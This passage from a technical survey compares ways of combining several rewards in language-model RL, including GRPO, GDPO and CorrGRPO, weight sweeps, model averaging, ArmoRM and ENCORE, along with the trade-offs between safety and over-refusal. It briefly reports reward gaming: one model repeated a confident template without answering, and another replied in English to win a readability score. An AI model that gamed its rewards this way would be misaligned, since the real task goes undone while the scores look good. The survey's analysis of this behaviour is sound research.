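Few experiments compare different ways of combining the same scores. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate reward models for about a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. He then combined their scores in seven ways:

- a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human preferences
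- the lowest score
- a soft version of the lowest score, which gives low scores more weight without ignoring the others
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores
- a low quantile, which focuses on the weakest third of the scores
- the median
- the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores

Policies trained with any of these functions clearly beat one trained with a single reward model for all the principles, but the differences between the functions were indistinguishable from noise. The functions Williams compared for accuracy also predicted human preferences about equally well. He concludes that splitting the judgment into separate principles may matter more than how the scores are combined.

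The evidence for this result is narrow because Williams compared the trained policies only on GPT-2-medium, a very small model by current standards, and used GPT-4-Turbo to judge the replies. The benefit of separate principles also shrank as the models grew.

The functions can rank two replies differently only when the principles disagree about them. If one reply is at least as good on every principle and better on some, the only usual formula that can rank it lower is the one that penalizes disagreement. An average win rate could therefore hide differences that appear only in a few cases of sharp conflict. In the four-reply example, the lowest-score rule gives the borderline answer 0.7 and the partial answer 0.6, so it ranks the borderline answer higher, as the product does. Both rules reject the unsafe answer, while a sum that puts enough weight on helpfulness ranks it first. Testing whether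 the formula matters for safety would require many prompts like this one and a count of severe failures separate from overall preference.

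## How scale and normalization change the weights

Two rewards added with equal weights can have unequal influence on the policy. GRPO and similar methods train only on the differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward that barely varies across those responses has little influence. Scores from different sources have no common unit, so their spreads can easily differ by a factor of ten.

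### A reward's spread sets its effective weight

Take one prompt and the group of responses that the policy generates for it. Each reward r_k has a mixture weight w_k, and across the group it has a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k. One can rewrite each score as r_k = μ_k + σ_k z_k, where z_k is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Subtracting the group average from the total removes every μ_k and leaves

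Σ w_k σ_k z_k

A reward's effective weight is its mixture weight times its spread, w_k σ_k. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for mixture weights of 1.

Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across the responses, while a rubric score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal mixture weights, the reward model influences the update ten times as strongly as the rubric and accounts for 99% of the variance of the total. Multiplying the rubric score by 10 would balance them, and 10 happens to be the factor Wang and Xiong chose for their extracted rules.

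The spread also changes as the policy learns. The reward from a yes-or-no rule that the policy satisfies with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when the policy follows the rule half the time, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. As the policy goes from 50% to 99%, the rule's effective weight falls to a fifth, even if the mixture weight stays the same. This may be harmless, since a rule that the policy nearly always follows needs little further training. But a balance that a developer tuned at the start of training may no longer hold at the end.

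In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of BLEURT (a learned measure of translation accuracy) and a readability score for Japanese text as the reward. With GRPO, readability rose for all three models and accuracy fell. The researchers attribute this to the wider spread of the readability scores. In an extreme case, a Llama model replied in English and scored 0.99 for readability because its reply contained no difficult Japanese words.

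When the researchers normalized each reward separately, accuracy stayed at or above its starting level. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, chose translations from models trained this way over those from the untrained models 69% to 89% of the time. For models trained with ordinary GRPO, the range was 36% to 66%.

### What GRPO does to a summed reward

With several rewards, the usual GRPO recipe adds them first and normalizes the total. For response j in a group,

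R_j = Σ w_k r_k,j

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all responses to that prompt, and A_j is the advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt's advantages a similar overall size. It rescales every reward by the same factor, so it doesn't correct the balance between them.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA pointed out in January 2026 that this division can also erase differences between groups. Suppose the policy writes two responses, and each can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. The table gives the advantages for three combinations of total reward. The GDPO values are from NVIDIA's alternative method, before its final rescaling step.

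| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without dividing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |

Under GRPO, all three cases produce the same advantages. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse and argue that a response better on both rewards should get a stronger signal than a response better on only one. In this two-response case, however, every method in the table favors the same response, and the methods differ only in how much weight they give the prompt relative to others in the batch.

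*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captioning, proves that a similar collapse affects continuous scores. If the other responses stay fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on the sum of its scores, so 0.9 and 0.1 have the same effect as 0.5 and 0.5. Any method that reduces several scores to one number loses some distinctions of this kind. GDPO also treats some combinations within a group as equal, though not the same ones as GRPO.

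### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, reverses the order of adding and normalizing:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation: A_k,j = (r_k,j − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k).
2. Multiply the results by the mixture weights and add them: A_j = Σ w_k A_k,j.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

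Ichihara and colleagues had already used the first two steps. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some of NVIDIA's training runs failed to converge without it.

Within one prompt, the method still computes a weighted sum, but reward k now has weight w_k/σ_k. Multiplying this by the reward's spread, σ_k, gives an effective weight of w_k, which the developer chose.

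Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the tool-calling task, the policy had to call the right software functions with the right inputs. Its outputs received a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. The mathematics task combined the correctness and length rewards described earlier. The table shows results for two model sizes on each task.

| Task and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
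|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 1.5B model: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calls, 1.5B model: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calls, 3B model: accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Tool calls, 3B model: correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, 1.5B model: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, 1.5B model: over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 4B model: accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
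| AIME, 4B model: over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs. On AIME, both GRPO and GDPO made responses much shorter but lowered accuracy, though GDPO lowered it less. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO left fewer responses over the length limit in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. GRPO's correctness score for the 1.5B model began to fall after about 400 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

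In the coding experiment with the conditioned length reward, models trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than models trained with GRPO on the four benchmarks, with similar response lengths. With the added reward for error-free code, the GDPO and GRPO models passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models produced fewer overlong responses and fewer faulty programs on all four benchmarks.

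Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to the finer distinctions that GDPO preserves. But GDPO also changes the effective weights of the rewards. In the tool-calling task, the correctness score has six times the range of the format check, so GRPO with a larger weight on format might have closed some of the gap with GDPO.

The ablation that skips division by the standard deviation supports the same conclusion. That version distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, yet the 1.5B model scored 0% on following the required format. This may be because, without the division, prompts whose responses differ greatly in correctness dominate the batch, and prompts whose responses differ only in format have little influence.

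### Measuring the imbalance directly

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model on mathematics problems without reference answers, using two rewards from the policy's own outputs, and measured how much each contributed to the gradient. The agreement reward is the share of the seven responses that reach the same final answer. The confidence reward measures how certain the policy was of each token it wrote. Each reward had a mixture weight of 0.5.

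When the researchers added the rewards before normalizing, the confidence reward's contribution to the gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's. When they normalized each reward separately, the two contributions were similar in size. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, peaked at 69.4% when the rewards were added first and fell to 46.5% by step 280. With separate normalization, it peaked at 73.0% and was 67.2% at step 280.

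Only the order of normalization differed between these runs, so the experiment is unusually clear evidence that the order matters. But it doesn't show that equal influence is best. Pooled normalization hurt performance here because the confidence reward had the larger spread and was less reliable. A model trained only on that reward scored 0% by step 240 because it had learned to repeat a confident-sounding template without ever giving an answer. If agreement had varied more than confidence, pooled normalization might have helped.

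### Rare successes and near ties

Dividing by a reward's own spread creates a different problem, because the spread depends on how many responses succeed. The table shows the normalized advantages for a yes-or-no reward in a group of eight responses.

| Responses that succeed | Each success | Each failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 2.83 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 2.16 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.87 |
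| 7 of 8 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 2.83 |

The gap between the normalized scores of passing and failing responses is how much passing the check is worth on a prompt. In a group of eight, this gap is about 50% larger when one response passes than when four do. In a group of 16, it is about twice as large when one passes as when eight do. The extra weight is useful if the only passing response is a correct answer to a hard problem, but if a grader accepted a wrong answer by mistake, the policy gets its strongest push towards an error.

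How few responses pass a check can also change which response ranks highest. Suppose that in a group of four, only response A passes the first check, only B and C pass the second, and D passes neither. With equal weights, A, B and C tie under GRPO. Under GDPO, before the batch step, A gets 0.63, B and C get 0.37 each, and D gets −1.37. A ranks highest because fewer responses passed the first check than the second, even though the two checks are equally important.

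The problem is worse with continuous scores from a reward model, because normalizing each reward separately can make a tiny difference count as much as a large one. Suppose the policy writes two replies. Reply A follows a formatting rule and earns 1 point, and reply B breaks it and earns 0. The reward model gives A 2.00 and B 2.01. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead means B has only a 50.25% chance of winning a comparison. GRPO adds the scores to get 3.00 for A and 2.01 for B, so A gets a positive advantage. GDPO normalizes each score first, which gives A +0.71 for the rule and −0.71 for the reward model's score. These cancel, so A gets no advantage even though it is the only reply that follows the rule.

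With more replies the effect is less extreme, but it occurs whenever a reward model gives all the replies in a group nearly equal scores. DeepMind avoided it in Sparrow by normalizing each score with a running standard deviation over many conversations, so a near tie on one prompt stays a near tie. *DVAO* (2026) adjusts the weights in the opposite direction from GDPO. It raises the weights of rewards that vary more within a group and treats low variance as mostly noise.

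### When the rewards conflict head-on

Separate normalization doesn't decide which reward should win. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three responses in which one reward gives 1, 1 and 0 and another gives 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages in this case. That is true for each reward on its own, but not for the sum when the weights are equal:

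| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized first reward | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.15 |
| Normalized second reward | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same cancellation happens in a group of any size if each response earns exactly one of two yes-or-no rewards. This could easily happen with a safety rule that rewards refusals and a helpfulness rule that rewards answers.

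GDPO handles a slight imbalance better. If the second reward has a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, GRPO's totals are 1, 1 and 0.9. Dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, the same as if the second reward didn't exist. GDPO gives 0.06, 0.06 and −0.12 before the batch step, so a small difference in weight has a small effect.

Some developers want one reward to take precedence in every conflict. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a rule for this. They normalize a primary reward and an auxiliary reward separately to get advantages A_p and A_a. With α as the auxiliary weight, the combined advantage is

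- A_p + α·A_a, if the two have the same sign or either is zero
- A_p · (1 − tanh(α·|A_a| / |A_p|)), if they have opposite signs

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A conflicting auxiliary reward can therefore shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but can't reverse its sign.

Suppose one of eight responses is correct and four are short. A short but wrong response has a primary advantage of −0.35 and an auxiliary advantage of 0.94. Adding them gives +0.58, so training makes this response more likely. The new rule gives about −0.004 with α = 1. A final normalization step can shift these values, but the correct response still ranks above every wrong one.

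The protection fails when all eight responses are wrong, because every primary advantage is then zero and the auxiliary reward alone determines the update. A conditioned length reward avoids this, but Yuan, Diao and colleagues object that such conditioning discards useful information about failed responses. Their objection is reasonable when the auxiliary reward measures something like clear reasoning, but less convincing when it measures length.

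They tested their method on Qwen3-8B with correctness as the primary reward and a limit of 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one.

| Training | Average accuracy, six mathematics benchmarks | Within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% |
| Priority-preserving | 59.9% | 87.6% |

GDPO did no better than GRPO in this comparison. The priority-preserving rule did much better than either, though the average gives each 30-problem AIME set as much weight as the larger benchmarks. The differences were smaller on a tool-use task with a penalty for unnecessary calls, where accuracy was 87.7% with GRPO, 86.9% with GDPO and 89.9% with the priority-preserving rule.

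### Correlated rewards

Separate normalization also ignores overlap between rewards. If two of three rewards measure almost the same thing, that quality gets nearly double weight.

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) approach correlation through GRPO's denominator. When rewards rise and fall together, their total varies more, so GRPO divides by a larger number and the advantages shrink. The size of this effect depends mostly on the rewards with the largest spreads. CorrGRPO removes the spreads from the denominator and keeps only the correlations:

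A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / √(Σ ρ_kl)

Here ρ_kl is the correlation between rewards k and l, and the sum covers every pair, including each reward with itself. A reward that doesn't vary in the group contributes nothing. For two rewards that do vary, the denominator is √(2 + 2ρ), which is 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.45 at −0.9. The same lead in total reward therefore counts about four times as much at −0.9, where the rewards mostly conflict, as it does at 0.9.

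All responses to a prompt share this denominator, so w_k σ_k still sets the balance between rewards within the prompt, as in GRPO. Hu and colleagues show that each prompt's update keeps its direction and changes only in size. In their illustration, one reward has about nine times the spread of each of the other two, and CorrGRPO leaves that ratio unchanged. It also doesn't undo the collapse in the two-response example, since totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages, −0.5 and 0.5, as totals of 0 and 2.

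It nevertheless beat GDPO in the coding tests, which used seven rewards. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

These results weaken the argument that reward collapse is GRPO's main problem, since a method that leaves it in place did better than one designed to remove it. But they don't establish that correlations between rewards are the main problem either. With seven correlated rewards, CorrGRPO's denominator can approach 7, which probably makes its advantages much smaller than GRPO's. Smaller advantages make any drift penalty relatively stronger and could also explain why the policy's outputs reportedly stayed more varied during training. A GRPO run with smaller updates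 would help distinguish between these explanations.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents on two rewards that can conflict, one for completing the user's task and one for resisting instructions planted by an attacker. They scored the agents on both goals together in Agent Security Bench, which they had not used for training. The 7B model scored 42.0% before training, 31.4% after GRPO and 47.9% after CorrGRPO. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for an 8B model, which scored 57.4% after GRPO and 58.6% after CorrGRPO. They did not include GDPO in this comparison.

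Bai, Liu and colleagues instead try to remove the overlap between rewards. Their method, RDPO, normalizes each reward and then whitens the rewards, using the correlations observed during training to make them roughly uncorrelated before adding them. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent of both, the pair has 1.95 times the influence of the third without whitening and 1.41 times with it. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the rewards are correlated, since two graders may agree because they share a bias or because they both recognize a good answer.

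If a task has only two rewards and they have equal spread, whitening multiplies both by the same factor, so it can't change the balance between them. Three of the four task types in RDPO's training mix have two rewards.

### Tests with learned rewards

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and rewards that a program can check. These rewards have few distinct values and fairly predictable errors. A reward model trained on human comparisons gives continuous, noisy scores and may confidently rank responses that people would hardly distinguish.

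Several experiments are closer to this case. The translation task combined a learned accuracy measure with a readability score, and separate normalization clearly helped. Ye and colleagues used language models to grade image captions for correctness, completeness and language, and also report better results with separate normalization than with GRPO. Yuan, Diao and colleagues applied their priority rule to models that process images and text, with safety as the primary reward and helpfulness as the auxiliary reward. They report safer replies with little loss of helpfulness.

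Bai, Liu and colleagues trained LongCat-Flash, Meituan's much larger model, on general writing, mathematics, coding and instruction following. For the writing prompts, they combined a preference-model score, a rubric score from a language model and a length reward. They found that GDPO often concentrated a prompt's advantages on a single response. To prevent this, RDPO compresses large gaps between neighboring scores before it places the responses on a common scale. They report that RDPO improved writing quality and instruction following and stayed broadly competitive on reasoning and coding.

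The compression limits the influence of a single outlying score, but it probably doesn't solve the problem of near ties. RDPO divides the compressed gaps by their sum, so the scores in a group fill the same range whether they differ by 0.01 or by 5. With only two replies, even a tiny gap between the reward model's scores would still cancel the penalty for breaking a rule.

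## Choosing and adjusting the weights

Normalizing each reward separately can bring its influence close to its stated mixture weight, but a developer still has to choose that weight. The most direct approach is to train policies at several weights and compare them. Developers can also average the parameters of finished models, learn the weights from data, or let the weights change during training.

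### Training at several weights

A sweep over two rewards, R_1 and R_2, trains one policy for each of several values of μ between 0 and 1, using the reward

(1 − μ)·R_1 + μ·R_2

The developer then scores every policy on both rewards and plots the results. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on both rewards and higher on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Switching from one policy on the front to another can raise the score on one reward only by lowering it on the other.

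Trying every combination of weights that sums to 1, in steps of 0.1, takes 11 training runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but is risky, because a small change in the weights can produce a very different policy, as Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups*. *SURF* (2026) addresses this by choosing weights that spread the resulting policies evenly along the Pareto front.

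Even a very fine grid can miss good compromises. Suppose that training can produce only three policies, with these invented scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 62 | 70 | 78 |
| C | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, but C never has the highest total. With a helpfulness weight of w, A gets 50 + 40w and B gets 90 − 40w, so one of them always gets at least 70. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The weights set the angle of a straight line, and the policy with the highest total is the first point the line touches as it moves inwards. The line always touches A or B before C, because C lies in a dent in the front between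 them.

Whether the dent matters depends on what the developer wants. Serving A to half the users and B to the other half would average 70 on both scores, which beats C. A single policy could match those averages by choosing at random between A's and B's replies, so the dent would disappear if training could reach every possible policy and only averages counted. But a developer has good reason to prefer C if they don't want half the replies to come from a policy with a safety score of 50.

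Other formulas can select C. Tchebycheff scalarization compares each policy with an ideal point, here 90 on both scores, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 40 for A and B but only 22 for C. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that adapt to stated preferences, a smooth version of this formula worked best on fronts with deep dents. Nobody knows the ideal point before training, so the researchers used an estimate that changed during training.

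Results from real weight sweeps can be hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The table shows their results for three fixed sets of weights, averaged over the checkpoints on each setup's Pareto front.

| Weights for accuracy, brevity and clarity | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
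| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% | 701 | 96.2% |
| One third each | 83.2% | 687 | 93.5% |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |

The policy with the lowest weight on accuracy was the most accurate, briefest and clearest. Writing shorter, clearer solutions may have helped accuracy, but differences of half a point could easily be chance. A developer would need several runs per setting to distinguish a trade-off from chance.

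### Averaging finished models

Rame and colleagues avoid most of these runs by combining the models' parameters instead of their rewards:

1. Starting from the same model, train one specialist for each reward.
2. Average the specialists' parameters, using θ = c_1·θ_1 + c_2·θ_2 for two rewards, where the coefficients c_1 and c_2 add up to 1.
3. Try different coefficients on validation prompts and keep the best.

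With two rewards, the method takes only two training runs, and trying another compromise requires generating replies but no further training. It works only if the averaged model's score on each reward is at least the average of the specialists' scores. This condition usually fails for two networks trained separately from scratch. It tends to hold for specialists that start from the same pretrained model, because their parameters tend to stay close enough together.

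In the language experiments, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with pairs of public reward models. They compared fronts by measuring the area between each one and an ideal point, so lower is better. The sweep did somewhat better on news summaries (0.340 against 0.367 for averaging), while averaging did slightly better on Reddit summaries (1.176 against 1.186).

The reward models in these tests did not conflict very sharply. For summaries, one judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. In the question-answering and assistant tests, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. A specialist trained to comply and another trained to refuse might diverge much more, and their average might then work less well.

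Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Bone Soups* how averaging can miss the best compromise even in a very simple case. Suppose a model has only two parameters, x and y, and the two rewards are

r_1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r_2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first specialist ends up at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so averaging their parameters gives (2, 0), where the average reward is −3.5. The average reward is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. The two points differ because r_2 falls four times as steeply as r_1 when y moves away from each reward's best value, and averaging the parameters doesn't account for this.

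Xie and colleagues address this problem by training each model on a mixture that favors one reward. If one model trains on 0.6·r_1 + 0.4·r_2 and the other on 0.4·r_1 + 0.6·r_2, the average of the two models is about (2, −0.58), almost the best point. The number of full training runs stays the same, but the developer has to choose how strongly each mixture should favor its main reward. They make this choice using shorter trial runs.

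### Learning weights from preferences

A sweep selects one set of weights for all prompts, but safety matters more for a request about explosives than for an arithmetic problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt.

ArmoRM first scores a reply on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. The researchers took an existing Llama-3 8B reward model, froze it, and trained one added layer to predict ratings from eight datasets. Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the reply, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score. They chose each multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

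A small network called a gate then reads the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected objectives. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss to train the gate on ten comparison datasets and froze the rest of the model, so this step needed only one GPU. Because the gate reads only the prompt, a policy can't change the weights by changing its reply.

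On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two replies, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the model it was built on. It gained about 11 points each on reasoning and difficult chat prompts, and 4.4 on safety, but lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. These figures don't isolate the gate's effect, because ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings and comparisons. Later work has used ArmoRM's 19 scores without the gate. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains policies on pairs of these scores and tests them on objectives left out of training.

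### Giving less weight to evenly spread ratings

A gate needs comparison data, and its weights can be hard to interpret. Li, Chen and colleagues propose a simpler method in *ENCORE* (AAAI 2026) that sets each rule's weight from the entropy of its ratings. Entropy is zero if every reply gets the same rating under a rule, and highest if all possible ratings occur equally often.

The researchers chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the replies in about 70,000 human-labeled pairs against each rule. They then checked how often each rule gave the human-preferred reply the higher rating. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.93 on the full set, and −0.84 and −0.96 on the two datasets that made it up. ENCORE therefore uses the weights

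w_k = exp(−H_k/2) / Σ exp(−H_j/2)

where H_k is the entropy of rule k and the sum covers all the rules. For example, a rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives 90% of replies the top rating and splits the rest evenly over the other four levels has an entropy of 0.46. The second rule's weight is 1.8 times the first's.

Li and colleagues tested several weightings of the same ten scores on RewardBench's safety tasks. These tasks include "Do Not Answer", a set of requests a model should refuse, and "should respond", a set of safe requests that sound dangerous.

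| Weighting | Do Not Answer | Should respond | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.6% | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Learned gate | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Overall, ENCORE scored 3.0 points higher than equal weights and 2.5 points higher than a gate like ArmoRM's. Most of the gain came from Do Not Answer. On safe requests, the gate did better than ENCORE, which ranked the wrong reply higher in more than a quarter of pairs. With a different starting model, ENCORE beat equal weights by 5.4 points, with the largest gain on safe requests. The researchers didn't train a policy on any of these rewards, so their effect on a finished model's behavior is unknown.

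The correlation is strong, but it covers only ten rules, and nothing guarantees a causal link. A rule that gave every reply the same rating would have zero entropy and so receive the highest weight, but it couldn't distinguish any two replies. A rule could also use all five ratings equally often and still rank every pair correctly. Li and colleagues' supporting theorem defines a high-entropy rule as one that doesn't rate correct replies higher than incorrect ones, so it assumes the link it is meant to explain. A developer with human labels can check each rule's accuracy directly. Entropy is more useful as a quick guess when labels are missing.

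### Changing the weights during training

All of these methods fix the weights, or the function that sets them, before the policy starts training. But rewards differ in how fast the policy learns them. In a tool-calling experiment in *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the correctness reward leveled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was only starting to rise. Once nearly all responses score about the same on a reward, normalizing it separately mostly amplifies noise.

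SAW lowers the weight of such a reward automatically. For each batch, it divides every reward's standard deviation by its mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, CV. Each reward's weight is then its share of the total:

w_k = CV_k / Σ CV_j

For a yes-or-no reward that the policy earns with probability p, the coefficient of variation (CV) is √((1 − p)/p). This is 3 when 10% of responses succeed, 1 at 50% and 0.1 at 99%. If the CV is the weight and the policy succeeds equally often on every prompt, GRPO multiplies the weight by the reward's spread, so the effective weight is proportional to the failure rate, 1 − p. A rule that the policy breaks 1% of the time then has a fiftieth of the influence of one it breaks half the time.

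This makes sense for a formatting rule, but a developer may care a great deal about the last 1% of safety violations. SAW lets developers multiply each reward by a separate priority weight, which they must choose themselves. Safe RLHF also changes a weight during training, but to keep harm within a stated limit.

The table compares SAW with an earlier adaptive method from Lu and colleagues, which favors rewards whose gradients agree with the overall direction of the update. The first two columns give accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Summaries get up to 10 points for quality and up to 10 for conciseness.

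| Method | Tool calls, 1.5B | Tool calls, 3B | Summaries, out of 20 | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 | |
| GRPO with gradient weighting | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 | 159–189% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 | 1–3% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 | |
| GDPO with gradient weighting | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 | 159–188% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 | 1–2% |

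SAW's clearest advantage is that it takes little compute. Its accuracy gains on tool calls range from 0.08 to 1.04 points, and averaging over four evaluation runs doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. For the summaries, the same language model supplied the training reward and the final score, so some of the gain may come from fitting that model's scoring. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time.

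Learned reward models pose a further problem because the CV depends on where zero falls on their scale, which is arbitrary. If a reward model's scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the CV is 0.1. Subtracting 9 from every score raises the CV to 1. He et al. acknowledge this weakness and suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch from every score.

Lu and colleagues also tried keeping the ratio between the rewards fixed and multiplying all of them, after each step, by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front. They report better results in several settings and worse ones in others. But GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which cancels any factor common to all rewards. If their GRPO runs included that division, the factor had essentially no effect on them, and the differences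 they showed were mostly chance.

### The yardstick has weights too

A sweep of the weights supplies options, but someone has to decide which point on the Pareto front is best. Averaging models requires a score for choosing the coefficients, and ArmoRM's gate learns from whichever comparisons its developers collect. Lu and colleagues measure progress by the size of the region below a front, but that size depends on the units of the scores and on where the region starts.

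Benchmarks also use weights. RewardBench gives four of its categories full weight and the fifth, a collection of older test sets, half weight. With these weights, a reward model with 340 billion parameters beats ArmoRM 89.3 to 89.0. If all five categories counted equally, ArmoRM would win 87.5 to 87.1.

The choice matters more for safety. In the human evaluation by Mu and colleagues, the policy trained on human safety data scored 100% for avoiding unsafe content and 84.70% for avoiding over-refusal, while the rule-based policy scored 97.27% and 97.01%. The researchers combined the two scores, a and b, into an F1 score, 2ab/(a + b), which was 91.7 for the policy trained on human data and 97.1 for the rule-based policy.

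Now suppose that safety counts k times as much as avoiding over-refusal. The policy trained on human data has the higher weighted average if

100k + 84.70 > 97.27k + 97.01

which simplifies to 2.73k > 12.31, or k > 4.5. A developer who considers an extra percentage point of unsafe replies five times as bad as an extra point of over-refusals should therefore choose the policy trained on human data. The helpfulness-only policy, at 93.64% and 98.13%, wins only if k is below about 0.3. Each of the three policies is the best choice for some developer.

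The break-even point is uncertain. The rule-based policy's safety rate has a standard error of 0.9 points, and moving the rate by one standard error in either direction puts the break-even point at 3.4 or 6.7. Other tests of the same two policies shift it more. The last row combines Llama Guard 2's ratings on WildChat with results on XSTest, a public set of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

| Test | Safety lead of human data | Over-refusal lead of rules | Break-even k |
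|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation | 2.73 points | 12.31 points | 4.5 |
| Internal automatic tests | 5.09 points | 10.55 points | 2.1 |
| WildChat and XSTest | 3.57 points | 4.0 points | 1.1 |

Much of this variation comes from the mix of prompts. If the safety rate in the human evaluation covers all 353 prompts, and every unsafe reply from the rule-based policy came from the 70 that called for a refusal, then about 14% of its replies to those 70 were unsafe. Counting only those prompts would lower the break-even point to about 0.9. Adding easy prompts to a safety test reduces the measured difference in safety, which has the same effect as giving safety a lower weight.

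A developer also needs to know how common each kind of request is. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and 1,000 are safe but sound dangerous. At the rates in the last row, the rule-based policy would give about 4 more unsafe replies and refuse 40 fewer safe requests than the policy trained on human data. The choice depends on whether one unsafe reply is worse than about 11 unnecessary refusals, which depends on what the unsafe replies contain.

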